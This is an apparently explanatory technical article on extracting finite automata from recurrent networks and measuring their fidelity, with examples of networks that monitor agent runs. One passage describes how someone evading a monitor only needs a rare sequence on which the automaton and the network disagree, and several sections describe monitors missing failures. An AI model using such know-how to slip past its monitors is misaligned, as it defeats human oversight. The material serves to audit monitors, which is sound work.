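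Random testing works better when counterexamples are more common. About half of all sequences of ten symbols contain 000, so a few random tests would almost certainly refute the first hypothesis in the example above. For the flawed network that overlooks three failures when they directly follow 40 or more successes, a test can refute the four-state table only if it contains 40 successes followed by three failures. The probability that a random sequence of 100 symbols does so is less than one in a hundred billion, so random testing would accept the table. Although such disagreements are rare among random sequences, an auditor might still care a great deal about this one, because a monitor could easily meet 40 successes in a row in practice.

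### Comparing the hypothesis with a partition

Weiss and colleagues use the hidden vectors, which random testing ignores. They maintain a coarse partition of the space of hidden vectors and use Omlin and Giles's procedure, which takes one sample vector from each region, to turn it into an automaton. This automaton and the hypothesis from L* are both guesses about the same network, so if they disagree on a sequence, at least one is wrong. Running the network on that sequence shows which.

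The comparison explores both automata in parallel:

1. Start from the network's start vector and the start state of the hypothesis. Follow the same symbols through both, and pair each region with the hypothesis state reached at the same time.
2. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a prefix, return that prefix to L* as a counterexample.
3. If a region that already has a partner turns up with a different hypothesis state, find a suffix that separates the two states. There must be one, because the hypothesis is minimal. Add the suffix to each prefix that led to the region and run the network on the results.
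4. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on one of these sequences, return that sequence to L*. Otherwise, the hypothesis was right to keep the prefixes apart and the partition was too coarse. Split this one region and start again.
5. If the exploration ends without a conflict, accept the hypothesis.

Several regions may share a hypothesis state, since the partition need not be minimal. Weiss and colleagues split a region with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. It draws a curved boundary that leaves as much space as possible around the vector that caused the conflict. Each split adds exactly one region, so the number of regions depends on how many conflicts arise, not on the length of the hidden vector.

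A coarse partition can also lead the method to accept a wrong automaton. Suppose that the whole space of the two-number network with the failure count starts as one region. The first hypothesis from L* has a single accepting state. From the start vector, both symbols lead to vectors that the network accepts and that lie in the same region. The method would therefore find no conflict and accept an automaton that never raises an alert.

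Weiss and colleagues guard against this in two ways. Before accepting a hypothesis, they test it on extra sequences, either one known accepted and one known rejected sequence or 100 short random ones. They also make the first split much more drastic than the later ones, dividing the whole space along each of the ten hidden numbers that differ most between the conflicting vectors. This can give up to 1,024 regions.

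In the example, testing 000 is enough for L* to reach the four-state hypothesis. The partition still has only one region, and the exploration now runs into conflicts. The table shows the results when each split cuts halfway between the two vectors, without the drastic first split.

| Region | First reached by | Then reached by | Separating suffix | Network's verdicts | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
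| whole space | empty prefix (Clear) | 0 (One) | 00 | 00 accept, 000 reject | between counts 0 and 1 |
| count 1 or more | 0 (One) | 00 (Two) | 0 | 00 accept, 000 reject | between counts 1 and 2 |
| count 2 or more | 00 (Two) | 000 (Alarm) | none | 00 accept, 000 reject | between counts 2 and 3 |

In each row, the network confirms the hypothesis, so the region has to be split. After three splits there are four regions, one for each state, and the exploration ends without a conflict.

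Finishing the exploration does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent, as Weiss and colleagues say. In this example, the exploration covers only prefixes of up to four symbols, because it does not continue from a region it has already reached. Suppose the network had a third hidden number, the length of the latest run of successes, and used it to overlook three failures after a run of 40 or more. The three splits would be the same, since the third number is 0 for every vector in the table. The exploration would follow one success from the start vector, land in the region it came from and go no further along that path. It would accept the four-state table, as random testing would. The drastic first split might help if it happened to divide the space along the third number, but nothing guarantees this.

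### Results on small languages

Weiss and colleagues first tried the method on seven GRUs, one for each Tomita grammar, each with a hidden state of 50 numbers. It recovered the correct automaton from each network in under a second. For three of the grammars, including the three-failures rule, the first counterexample came from the random samples. Random testing alone also recovered all seven automata, in about ten seconds each.

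They then applied it to the 180 networks on which they had tested quantisation and k-means. They gave each extraction 30 seconds, then took the latest hypothesis. The table gives averages over ten networks for languages with three symbols.

| Network, hidden numbers | States in the true DFA | Seconds | States extracted | Agreement at length 10 | Agreement at length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
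| GRU, 50 | 5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GRU, 500 | 5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GRU, 50 | 10 | 29.1 | 76.2 | 97% | 92% |
| GRU, 100 | 10 | 13.9 | 23.3 | 100% | 100% |
| GRU, 500 | 10 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 50 | 5 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 500 | 5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM, 50 | 10 | 31.0 | 67.8 | 92% | 88% |
| LSTM, 100 | 10 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 100% | 99% |
| LSTM, 500 | 10 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |

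Most extractions ended within the time limit. The method did particularly well on LSTMs, where k-means had struggled.

The larger networks gave the smaller automata, probably because they had learned their languages better. L* never returns more states than the network's own minimal automaton has, so a network that had learned a ten-state language perfectly could not yield 23 states. At least some of the GRUs with 100 hidden numbers must therefore have deviated from their languages, although their average test accuracy rounds to 100%. In these cases, the extra states are a sign of a defect that the test set did not show. The smallest networks had learned the ten-state languages visibly less well, and their automata had around 70 states but still did not fully capture the networks.

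These results depend heavily on the two safeguards. Weiss and colleagues repeated the experiment without random samples and with a first split along only one hidden number. In 17 of the 18 combinations of network and language size, the automata averaged fewer than three states, and the method usually accepted the first hypothesis without finding a counterexample. Agreement at length 100 fell to between 54% and 74%. The experiment shows that gradual refinement tends to stop far too early without the safeguards, but it does not show which safeguard matters more, because they removed both together.

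### Balanced parentheses

On small languages, random testing seemed nearly as good as refinement. To find a case where they differ, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to accept sequences of parentheses and the letters a to z if the parentheses balance. No DFA is equivalent to this rule, so L* cannot finish on a network that has truly learned it, but L* can produce a series of automata that each handle deeper nesting than the last. Random testing and refinement each had 400 seconds per network.

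| Network | Source of counterexamples | Deepest nesting handled | Agreement on the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | refinement | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random testing | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | refinement | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random testing | 3 | 94.19% |

Refinement found counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), almost all without letters, and none took more than 14 seconds to find. On the GRU, it eventually returned an unbalanced sequence that the network wrongly accepts. Random testing took 33 seconds to find its second counterexample for the GRU, (()i)ma, and nearly four minutes to find its third for the LSTM. It found no more in the remaining time.

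The difference arises because nested sequences are rare in random samples. The random tester drew all 28 symbols with equal probability, so a four-symbol sequence would be (()) about once in 615,000 draws, and a six-symbol sequence would be ((())) about once in 480 million. Longer sequences improve the odds slightly because letters can stand between the parentheses. A tester that favoured parentheses or altered known balanced sequences would surely have done better. An auditor who knows what important sequences look like could build such a tester, but refinement found them without this knowledge.

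### A simpler way to split regions

Training a support vector machine for every split takes time. Wickramasinghe and colleagues instead use a flat boundary halfway between the two conflicting vectors, h₁ and h₂. The sign of z · (x − m) determines which side a vector x is on, where z = h₂ − h₁ and m is the midpoint of h₁ and h₂. Computing the sign takes a few arithmetic operations, and the boundary always separates the two vectors.

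The tests of the method covered the seven Tomita grammars and 20 other small languages, with one LSTM and one GRU for each. Every network had a hidden state of 16 numbers, and each extraction had a time limit of ten seconds. The extracted automaton matched its network on every test sequence for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. For the LSTM trained on the three-failures rule, the extraction produced the correct four-state automaton from a partition with six regions.

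The tests covered only sequences of up to 15 symbols, or 10 for languages with three symbols. The equivalence check works through sequences in order of length, so the method may already have used many of the test sequences to correct the automaton. A perfect match on these tests is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on sequences of 1,000 symbols.

The hardest language had a simple rule, which was that the fifth symbol from the end must be a 1. But an automaton for it has to remember the last five symbols, which takes 2⁵ = 32 states. When time ran out, the method had extracted a 28-state automaton that agreed with the LSTM on only 68% of sequences, although the LSTM itself was 99% accurate.

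For grammar 5, the extracted automaton was faithful to an inaccurate network. The LSTM was only 83% accurate, and half of the sequences it accepted should have been rejected. The automaton had four states, the same number as the correct one, and classified every test sequence as the network did, including those the network got wrong. A network that accepted every sequence of even length would have exactly these scores. The LSTM had probably learned something close to that rule, though it must have departed from it somewhere, because the rule needs only two states.

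Splitting was faster with flat boundaries than with support vector machines, and the difference was statistically significant for both types of network. Many runs used the full ten seconds with either method, so the time of the last change to the automaton or the partition is more informative than the total time. For the LSTM on the three-failures rule, the last change came at 1.8 seconds with flat boundaries and 2.6 seconds with support vector machines. Starting from k-means clusters reduced the number of splits, but computing the clusters took as much time as the reduction saved.

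### Is L* stable across networks?

Weiss and colleagues mostly tested well-trained networks. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) examined how much results vary between training runs, including runs that stopped early. They trained 3,600 networks of four types on the Tomita grammars and four languages of balanced brackets, with ten random initialisations for each setting. They compared L*, as used by Weiss and colleagues, with two clustering methods.

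On the Tomita grammars, automata from L* and from clustering were about equally accurate when the networks were perfectly trained, but they differed greatly in size. Grammar 5 needs four states, but L* produced automata with more than 200 states for three of the four network types, while those from clustering mostly had fewer than ten. Dave and colleagues also stopped some training runs once the network passed 85% accuracy on a validation set. L* failed to extract a valid automaton from the LSTMs and GRUs trained this way on grammars 3 and 7, whereas clustering still gave fairly stable results. They conclude that clustering is the better method, especially for imperfect networks.

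That conclusion depends on what the automaton is for. Dave and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the intended language. They also extracted five automata per network by clustering and kept the one that did best on a labelled validation set, which favours automata that ignore the network's mistakes. This makes sense for someone who wants to recover the intended rule from a noisy network, but an auditor wants to see the mistakes. If L* returns 200 states, the network's own minimal automaton has at least 200, so an automaton with fewer than ten must disagree with the network on some strings. Those strings may be very rare, though, and a 200-state automaton is too large to be useful to someone who has to read it.

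On balanced brackets, LSTMs and GRUs with enough hidden units came close to 100% accuracy, yet the automata that L* extracted from them often scored below 50%, worse than guessing. The low-scoring automata were therefore unfaithful to the networks as well as inaccurate. Across training runs, the accuracy of the automata that L* extracted from GRUs and multiplicative integration networks often had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 percentage points, compared with 5 to 15 for clustering. For second-order networks, it was only 0.5 to 3 points under both methods. Dave and colleagues observed that L* depended heavily on its initial counterexamples, especially for brackets. This fits with the poor performance of Weiss and colleagues' method once its safeguards were removed.

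## What does it mean to call the automaton faithful?

Dave and colleagues scored their automata against the intended language, whereas fidelity is agreement with the network. Putting a number on it requires a distribution D, which assigns a probability to every sequence. The fidelity of an automaton A to a network R is then the probability that both give the same verdict on a sequence x drawn from D:

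fidelity = P(A(x) = R(x))

*Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Yovine and Visca, 2021) uses the complement of fidelity, which is the probability that exactly one of the automaton and the network accepts a sequence x drawn from a given distribution. The same automaton and network can have a very different fidelity under another distribution, so a figure such as "99% faithful" means little unless the distribution is stated.

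### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose that a network and an automaton both classify 1,000 test sequences whose true labels are known.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton right | 890 | 90 |
| Automaton wrong | 10 | 10 |

On 1,000 strings, the network is 90% accurate and the automaton 98%. Both are right on 890 strings and both are wrong on 10. Since there are only two possible verdicts, they also agree when both are wrong, so the fidelity is (890 + 10)/1,000, or 90%. The automaton corrects 90 of the network's 100 errors, and each correction counts as a disagreement. Whenever the two accuracies differ by 8 points, fidelity can be at most 92%. An auditor would prefer an automaton that reproduced all 100 errors, even though it would be only 90% accurate.

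The gap can be much larger in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a network on the three-failures rule. After 40 passes through the training data, it classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly, but only about 1% of random 200-symbol strings. The automaton they extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so it agreed with the network on only about 1% of them. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible benefit, because an extracted automaton could handle long sequences better than its network. But if this network were a monitor in use, it would miss almost every long run with three failures in a row, and the automaton would not reveal the problem.

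### High scores that mean little

If a monitor alerts on 1% of sequences, an automaton that never alerts has a fidelity of 99%. Uniformly random strings can cause the opposite problem. Under the three-failures rule, the share of strings without 000 is 49% at length 10, 21% at length 20 and 0.03% at length 100. An automaton that rejects everything would therefore agree with a correct network on 99.97% of random strings of length 100. Wang and colleagues observed a similar effect in two incorrect automata that were 93% and 98% accurate on short strings. The automata made fewer mistakes as the strings got longer, probably because a growing share of the strings should be rejected.

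Random strings also seldom contain the patterns that matter, such as the nested brackets on which random testing stalled in the balanced-parentheses experiment. Weiss and colleagues therefore generated the training sequences for their small languages by favouring transitions that keep as many states as possible within reach, which delays entry into a dead state such as Alarm. They reported each automaton's agreement with its network on these sequences and on random strings of four lengths. This sampling requires knowing the true DFA. For a monitor of real processes, recorded runs are the obvious substitute, though they may contain few of the failures that most concern the auditor.

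Agreement on all short strings would show that the automaton matches the network exactly if the network were known to be equivalent to a small DFA, because two DFAs with m and n states that differ at all differ on some string of fewer than m + n symbols. But the number of states needed to match a trained network is unknown and may be infinite. For example, the flawed network that misses three failures after 40 successes agrees with the four-state table on every string of up to 42 symbols.

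Missing transitions can also inflate a score, as they did for the quantised automata. Multiplying coverage by agreement on the covered sequences corrects for this, so perfect agreement on 13% of sequences counts as 13% overall. Huang and colleagues send every missing transition to one extra state with no way out, so their automata can read every sequence. How often a run ends up in that state is therefore more informative than coverage, and this happened for fewer than one in 10,000 test prefixes.

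### Measures for monitors

For a monitor, comparing alerts is more useful than comparing all verdicts. Recall is the share of the network's alerts that the automaton also raises, and precision is the share of the automaton's alerts that the network also raises. Both are measured here against the network's output, whereas they are usually measured against the true labels. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

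| Automaton | Alerts raised | Shared with the network | Plain agreement | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never alerts | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
| alerts selectively | 120 | 90 | 99.6% | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| always alerts | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 2% |

Plain agreement barely separates the useless automaton in the top row from the fairly good one below it, while recall separates them clearly.

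An automaton that gives each state a risk instead of a verdict also needs a rule for which states raise an alert. Huang and colleagues choose the set of states with the highest F1 against the GRU's alerts on one set of runs, then measure precision and recall on other runs. Using the same runs for both steps would overstate how well the automaton matches the GRU's alerts.

One can also compare risk scores without choosing any alert rule. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) measures how well a model ranks prefixes that lead to failure above the rest. One lowers the alert threshold step by step, computes precision and recall against the actual outcomes each time, and plots one against the other. When no two scores are equal, the area that Huang and colleagues compute is the average of the precision at each failing prefix, going down the ranking. Take six prefixes, three of them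 failing (F) and three safe (S):

- The network ranks them F, F, S, F, S, S. The precision at the three failing prefixes is 1, 1 and 3/4, so the area is 0.92.
- The automaton ranks them F, S, F, F, S, S. The precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the area is 0.81.

The automaton retains 0.81/0.92, or 88%, of the network's ranking quality. But this ratio compares the two models' accuracies, so it is only indirect evidence of fidelity. Two models can have the same area under the curve but make their mistakes on different prefixes.

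An automaton may also have high retention without separating failing runs from successful ones. A model that gives every prefix the same score has an area equal to the share of failing prefixes. In one of Huang and colleagues' settings, which predicts eventual failure on browser tasks, 80% of the test prefixes belong to failing runs and the GRU's area is 0.953, so a constant score would retain 84%. Good ranking doesn't guarantee usable alerts either, since some of their automata retained over 90% but never alerted under the limit set on false alarms.

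An alert that comes ten steps late may be worthless, so timing should be measured separately. Huang and colleagues subtract the step at which the GRU first alerts from the step at which the automaton first alerts, and average this lag over the runs in which both alert. A positive lag means the automaton alerts later. The average leaves out runs in which only one alerts, and early and late alerts can cancel out, so it is best read together with recall and the spread of the lags.

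### The guarantee from random testing

All these figures are estimates from a sample. For plain agreement, the sample can also give a guarantee, which makes random testing an attractive substitute for equivalence queries. Angluin gave the argument in 1988, and Mayr and colleagues apply it to recurrent networks. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable probability of disagreement, and δ is the acceptable risk that the procedure returns an automaton whose probability of disagreement exceeds ε.

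1. Suppose that the automaton disagrees with the network with a probability greater than ε. A single random sequence then fails to reveal a disagreement with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. If the sequences are independent, all q of them fail to do so with a probability below (1 − ε)^q, which is at most e^(−εq).
3. L* may propose several automata, and each test is another chance for a bad one to pass. The procedure therefore allows the i-th test a risk of only δ/2ⁱ. These risks are δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which never add up to more than δ.
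4. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for q gives the number of sequences for the i-th test:

q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and i = 1, this is 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 368.9, so 369 sequences are enough.

| Tolerance ε | Risk δ | Test i | Sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 | 369 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 993 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 1 | 830 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1 | 36,889 |

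Reducing δ enlarges the sample only a little because δ enters the formula through a logarithm, whereas dividing ε by 100 multiplies the sample size by 100. The formula does not depend on the network's size or design. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (Da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses the same formula for transformers and extracts grammars for nested languages from them.

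The guarantee applies only if the last automaton passes its test. L* might never produce such an automaton for a network that no DFA matches, so Mayr and colleagues stop it once the automaton reaches a set number of states. They prove a weaker bound for an automaton that fails its last test. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.6% after one disagreement and 7.8% after five.

In one experiment, on an LSTM trained on the action sequences of a car's cruise control, the average bound on disagreement was 7.3% when the target was at most 1%, and 22.7% when the target was 0.1%. Setting a stricter target does not make the automaton more faithful if the limit on its size is too low.

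### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits how often the automaton and the network disagree, but not how much a disagreement matters. The four-state table would match the flawed network within any tolerance that anyone is likely to test, because the defect appears so rarely. Detecting it would take several hundred billion test sequences, or a distribution in which long runs of successes are common.

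Someone trying to evade a monitor can choose which sequences to submit, and needs only one that the automaton rejects and the network accepts, however improbable it is under D. Searching for such sequences, as Weiss and colleagues do using the hidden vectors, is a better defence than random testing, but a search that finds none gives no bound on how often the automaton and network disagree. Da Silva and Yovine explain why in a related setting. Their learner tries malformed sequences as it runs, and if the transformer accepts even one, the assumption that it accepts only well-formed sequences is false. If it accepts none, that is weak evidence of how often it would accept malformed sequences in general, because the path the learner took determined which ones it tried.

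An auditor can have both by searching first and then testing the final automaton on a fresh random sample. Because the auditor runs only one such test, it needs no correction for repeated attempts, and 300 sequences without a disagreement are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

If the monitor is later used on sequences from another distribution, the probability of disagreement is at most cε, provided no sequence has become more than c times as likely. A 1% bound therefore rises to 10% when c is 10. There is no bound if sequences appear that had no chance of being sampled. Agent monitors face this risk whenever the agent or its tasks change. Huang and colleagues took their test runs from tasks that also occur in the training data, and they did not measure performance on unseen tasks or agents.

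The argument also requires independent samples. Prefixes of the same run overlap, so a thousand prefixes from ten runs are not a thousand independent samples. Huang and colleagues' 5,692 test prefixes for browser tasks, for example, come from 604 runs. To apply the formula, one should sample whole runs and count a run as a disagreement if the automaton and the network differ anywhere in it.

### Same verdicts, different mechanisms

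Even a perfectly faithful automaton doesn't show how the network reaches its verdicts. Two networks could follow the three-failures rule exactly but work differently. One counts the current run of failures and stays at 3 once it gets there, while the other remembers the last two symbols and whether 000 has ever occurred. They give the same verdict on every sequence, so by the Myhill–Nerode criterion they have the same minimal automaton, the four-state table. Its state Two corresponds to a count of 2 in the first network and a memory of two 0s in the second, and the table doesn't show which network it came from.

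Swapping the complete hidden vectors of two prefixes in the same state would not reveal the difference either, because every continuation gets the same verdict after both. Detecting it would require examining or altering parts of the vector.

An approximate automaton is even weaker evidence about the network's mechanism. Two automata that each disagree with the network on 1% of sequences can disagree with each other on up to 2%, and they may have quite different states.

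How much this matters depends on the auditor's question. A monitor affects the process it watches only through its alerts, so matching behaviour is enough to establish which event sequences trigger them. The mechanism matters if someone trains the network further, because two networks that give identical verdicts today may change in different ways. It can also matter when the network's inputs contain more information than the automaton's symbols. Huang and colleagues' GRU reads probabilities over the possible events at each step, while the automaton reads only the most likely event, a simplification known as hardening. Two networks that agree on every sequence of definite events could still respond differently to a step that is 60% one event and 40% another.

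## What does an exact automaton cost?

An automaton that agreed with the network on every sequence would make fidelity scores unnecessary. Some networks have no such automaton, and when one exists, it can be far larger than the automaton for the intended rule, even if the network departs from that rule on very few sequences.

### Networks that count

A network matches a DFA only if the Myhill–Nerode criterion sorts its prefixes into finitely many groups, and counting can break this condition. Suppose a network accepts a sequence of brackets when every opening bracket has its closing bracket. Five closing brackets lead to acceptance after five opening brackets, but not after six. Prefixes with different numbers of unclosed brackets therefore belong to different groups, and because that number has no limit, no DFA matches the network.

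Whether a trained network can count depends on its design. An LSTM can add one to a memory cell for every opening bracket and subtract one for every closing bracket, because the cell's value is not confined to a fixed range. GRUs and Elman networks with tanh keep every hidden value between −1 and 1. Merrill and Tsilivis describe experiments in which LSTMs learned to count and the other two designs did not. They warn that a DFA extracted from an LSTM may only approximate more complex behaviour.

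A limit on nesting depth makes the number of groups finite, but not necessarily small. With several types of bracket, an automaton has to track which brackets are open and in what order. Any two different lists of open brackets belong to different groups, because the closing brackets that complete one do not complete the other. With k types there are kⁱ lists of length i, so matching brackets up to depth d takes 1 + k + k² + … + kᵈ states, plus a dead state for sequences that break the rule.

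| Bracket types | Depth 3 | Depth 8 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 16 | 512 | 2,097,152 |
| 3 | 41 | 9,842 | about 5.2 billion |

This problem would arise for a monitor that checks whether an agent closes its files, locks and connections in the reverse order of opening them. The rule is easy to describe, but its automaton has 9,842 states when up to eight of these can be open at once.

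### How many states fit into a small network?

On a real computer, even a network that counts has an exact DFA, because it can have only finitely many hidden vectors. But with sixteen 32-bit numbers in each vector, the limit is 2⁵¹² vectors, which is too large to be a useful bound in practice. The number of states actually needed can also be large. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can count up by ones only to 2²⁴, after which adding one no longer changes it. An exact automaton for a network that counts brackets this way would need at least 16.7 million states, and would reproduce the rounding error as well as the counting rule.

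The number of hidden units is a poor guide to the number of states. A network of D threshold units, each of which outputs 0 or 1, can store the last D symbols if every unit copies its neighbour's last value. It can then check whether the D-th symbol from the end is a 1. The minimal automaton for this rule has 2ᴰ states. Five units are therefore enough for the 32-state language that Wickramasinghe and colleagues' extraction failed to recover within its time limit, and 50 units would correspond to about 10¹⁵ states.

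The same happens when a network tracks several facts at once. A monitor that records which of 20 permissions an agent holds, and accepts only if the agent has given them all back, needs 20 numbers. A DFA can't store these separately, so it needs one state for every combination, or 1,048,576 states.

For automata without such structure, the gap is smaller. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) reviews how many threshold units a network needs to simulate an automaton with m states. In 1977 Dewdney gave a construction using on the order of m^¾ units for a fixed alphabet. In 1995 Indyk reduced this to the order of √m for two symbols and proved that some automata need that many. So D units are enough for any two-symbol automaton with up to roughly D² states. The network is no smaller than the automaton when measured in weights, since √m units have about m connections between them.

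Some designs do not allow even this saving. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) considers networks that update the hidden vector only by multiplying it by a matrix and adding a constant, with no tanh or threshold. For one particular automaton with B states, such a network needs B − 1 hidden numbers.

### The price of one mistake

An exact automaton also has to reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose a network follows the three-failures rule on every sequence except 101, which it wrongly rejects. To distinguish 101 from every other sequence, the automaton needs a path of new states that follows it symbol by symbol.

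| State | Read so far | On 0, go to | On 1, go to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (start) | nothing | One | P1 | accept |
| P1 | 1 | P2 | Clear | accept |
| P2 | 10 | Two | P3 | accept |
| P3 | 101 | One | Clear | reject |

Any symbol that departs from 101 leads back to the original four states, which are unchanged. The automaton now has eight states.

In general, a single misjudged string w of length n adds n + 1 states to this automaton, one for each prefix of w including the empty one. The Myhill–Nerode criterion shows that none of them is redundant:

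- A path state differs from its ordinary counterpart, because the rest of w gets the wrong verdict from the path state and the right one from the counterpart.
- Two path states with the same counterpart differ from each other, because different remainders of w lead to the mistake.
- Two path states with different counterparts also differ. Any two of the four ordinary states disagree on infinitely many continuations, and one exception on each side cannot cancel that.

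The original four states are still needed, because infinitely many other strings lead to each of them. One misclassified string of 12 symbols thus takes the automaton from 4 states to 17, although the network is wrong on only one of the 4,096 strings of that length. A hundred misclassified strings of 20 symbols could add as many as 2,100 states, or somewhat fewer if the strings share beginnings or endings. The four-state table would still agree with the network on 99.99% of strings of that length.

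The number of extra states therefore does not measure how serious a defect is. If a network overlooks three failures after 40 or more successes, it is wrong on infinitely many sequences, and an exact automaton needs at least 37 extra states to reproduce the error. The automaton needs 41 extra states if the network misjudges just one string of 40 symbols.

### Giving up finitely many sequences

Hyper-minimisation removes the states that serve only such isolated exceptions. It looks for the smallest DFA that disagrees with a given one on only finitely many sequences. Badr and Shipman (2018), in *The DFAs of Finitely Different Languages*, describe a procedure:

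1. Minimise the automaton in the ordinary way.
2. Mark every state that only finitely many sequences reach. These are the states that lie on no loop and that no loop leads to.
3. Look for a marked state p and another state q that give the same verdict on all but finitely many continuations. *Optimal Hyper-Minimization* (2011) calls such states almost-equivalent.
4. Delete p, redirect its incoming arrows to q, and repeat until no such pair remains.

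Merging state p into state q changes exactly x × z verdicts, where x is the number of sequences that lead to p and z is the number of continuations on which p and q give different verdicts. In the 17-state automaton, only the empty sequence leads to the start state, which differs from Clear on one continuation, the misjudged string. Merging the start state into Clear therefore changes one verdict and makes Clear the new start state. The other 12 path states become unreachable, so the automaton is back to four states.

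Badr and Shipman prove that the merges, done in any order, always leave the smallest possible number of states. Their procedure is slow, but *Hyper-Minimization for Deterministic Register Automata* (2026) cites a later algorithm that takes on the order of n log n steps for n states, as fast as ordinary minimisation.

The most useful result for an auditor is that two minimised automata have identical unmarked parts if they differ on only finitely many sequences. Hyper-minimisation therefore cannot remove a defect that recurs indefinitely. In the network that misses three failures after 40 successes, it keeps all the states that count successes, because they differ from one another on infinitely many continuations.

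"Finitely many" can still be a very large number. Suppose a network follows the three-failures rule but accepts every sequence of fewer than 50 symbols. Its exact automaton has to count the early steps and has 192 states. Hyper-minimisation reduces it to the four-state table, which disagrees with the network on every sequence of fewer than 50 symbols that contains 000, about 10¹⁵ sequences in all. If the agent's runs never last 50 steps, the network never raises an alert, while the four-state table raises one at every third failure in a row.

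K-minimisation prevents this by letting the smaller automaton disagree with the original only on sequences of fewer than k symbols. *On minimising automata with errors* (Gawrychowski, Jeż and Maletti, 2011) gives a fast algorithm that can handle every k in a single run. For the 17-state automaton, k-minimisation keeps all 17 states when k is 12 or less and returns the four-state table when k is 13 or more.

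An auditor might prefer to limit the number of disagreements directly, but this is much harder. Gawrychowski and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether some DFA has at most s states and at most m disagreements with a given DFA. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case. Their proof turns a map-colouring problem into an automaton with one state for each region and one symbol for each border. Reducing this automaton to 14 states means merging all the regions into three groups, and every pair of neighbours in the same group adds disagreements. An automaton within both limits exists only if three colours are enough for the map.

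Hyper-minimal automata are also not unique. They can differ in which marked states accept, so two auditors could obtain different summaries of the same network. Because hyper-minimisation starts from an exact automaton, it makes the result easier to read but no easier to extract.

### Can anyone check that an automaton is exact?

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to compare the two. Their networks are language models, which assign a weight to every string, and their automata have probabilities on their transitions.

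| Question | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do both assign the same weight to every string? | ReLU units, exact arithmetic | undecidable |
| Do they agree on every string up to length m? | ReLU units, exact arithmetic | EXP-hard |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string? | weights add up to 1 | decidable |
| Do they differ by more than c on any string up to length N? | weights add up to 1 | NP-hard |

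The undecidability proof uses a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network ignores the symbols it reads and runs a computer program inside its hidden vector, one step per symbol. The proof compares it with an automaton that has one state and stops with probability ½ at every step. The network gives the same probabilities as the automaton until the program halts, so the two are equivalent only if the program runs forever. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Nor can any algorithm compute a distance between such networks and automata, because a distance of zero would mean that they are equivalent.

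Marzouk and de la Higuera's construction carries over to a classifier with a readout. If the readout rejects once the program has halted, the program must run forever for the network to match the one-state automaton that accepts every string. The two authors do not treat classifiers themselves, and they leave open whether one can decide if the strings above a given weight are exactly those that a DFA accepts.

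These results are less discouraging for an auditor than they look. The undecidability proof relies on storing the program's memory in fractions with unlimited digits. A real network has finitely many hidden vectors, so an exhaustive search would eventually settle the question, though not in any realistic time. The EXP-hardness result means that the work can grow exponentially with the number of digits in m. Its proof uses a one-symbol alphabet, which has only m + 1 strings of length m or less. Checking them all is easy when m is a hundred, so the proof shows difficulty only for astronomically long strings.

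The NP-hardness result applies to realistic networks, including LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in a few bits. However, the network in the proof has no memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton, which, unlike a DFA, follows many paths at once.

A different argument shows that comparing a classifier with a DFA is also hard. Given a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", one can build a network that reads a true or false value for each variable, records which clauses are satisfied, and accepts if all of them are satisfied at the end. This network differs from the one-state DFA that rejects everything exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for comparing every network with even a one-state DFA, on strings of a given length, would therefore prove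 that P = NP.

This describes the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check. But the argument explains why equivalence checks for recurrent networks rely on sampling or incomplete searches.

### When L* does not finish

Weiss and colleagues report that, for some networks, L* can take a long time and produce automata with more than 30,000 states. One experiment with different time limits shows that the extra states can do little to improve the automaton's agreement with the network. The networks had learned random languages with ten states and ten symbols, but with only 74 to 79% accuracy. The table gives averages over ten networks, with agreement measured on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

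| Network, hidden numbers | States after 50 seconds | Agreement | States after 1,000 seconds | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 116 | 85% | 810 | 90% |
| LSTM, 100 | 113 | 77% | 728 | 82% |
| GRU, 50 | 132 | 86% | 830 | 89% |
| GRU, 100 | 141 | 76% | 780 | 81% |

When L* ran 20 times as long, it produced five to seven times as many states, but agreement rose by only three to five points. L* spent most of the time filling its table of prefixes and suffixes. The equivalence queries that find counterexamples took less than 1.5 seconds on average, whereas in every 1,000-second run L* spent more than five minutes on a single new hypothesis.

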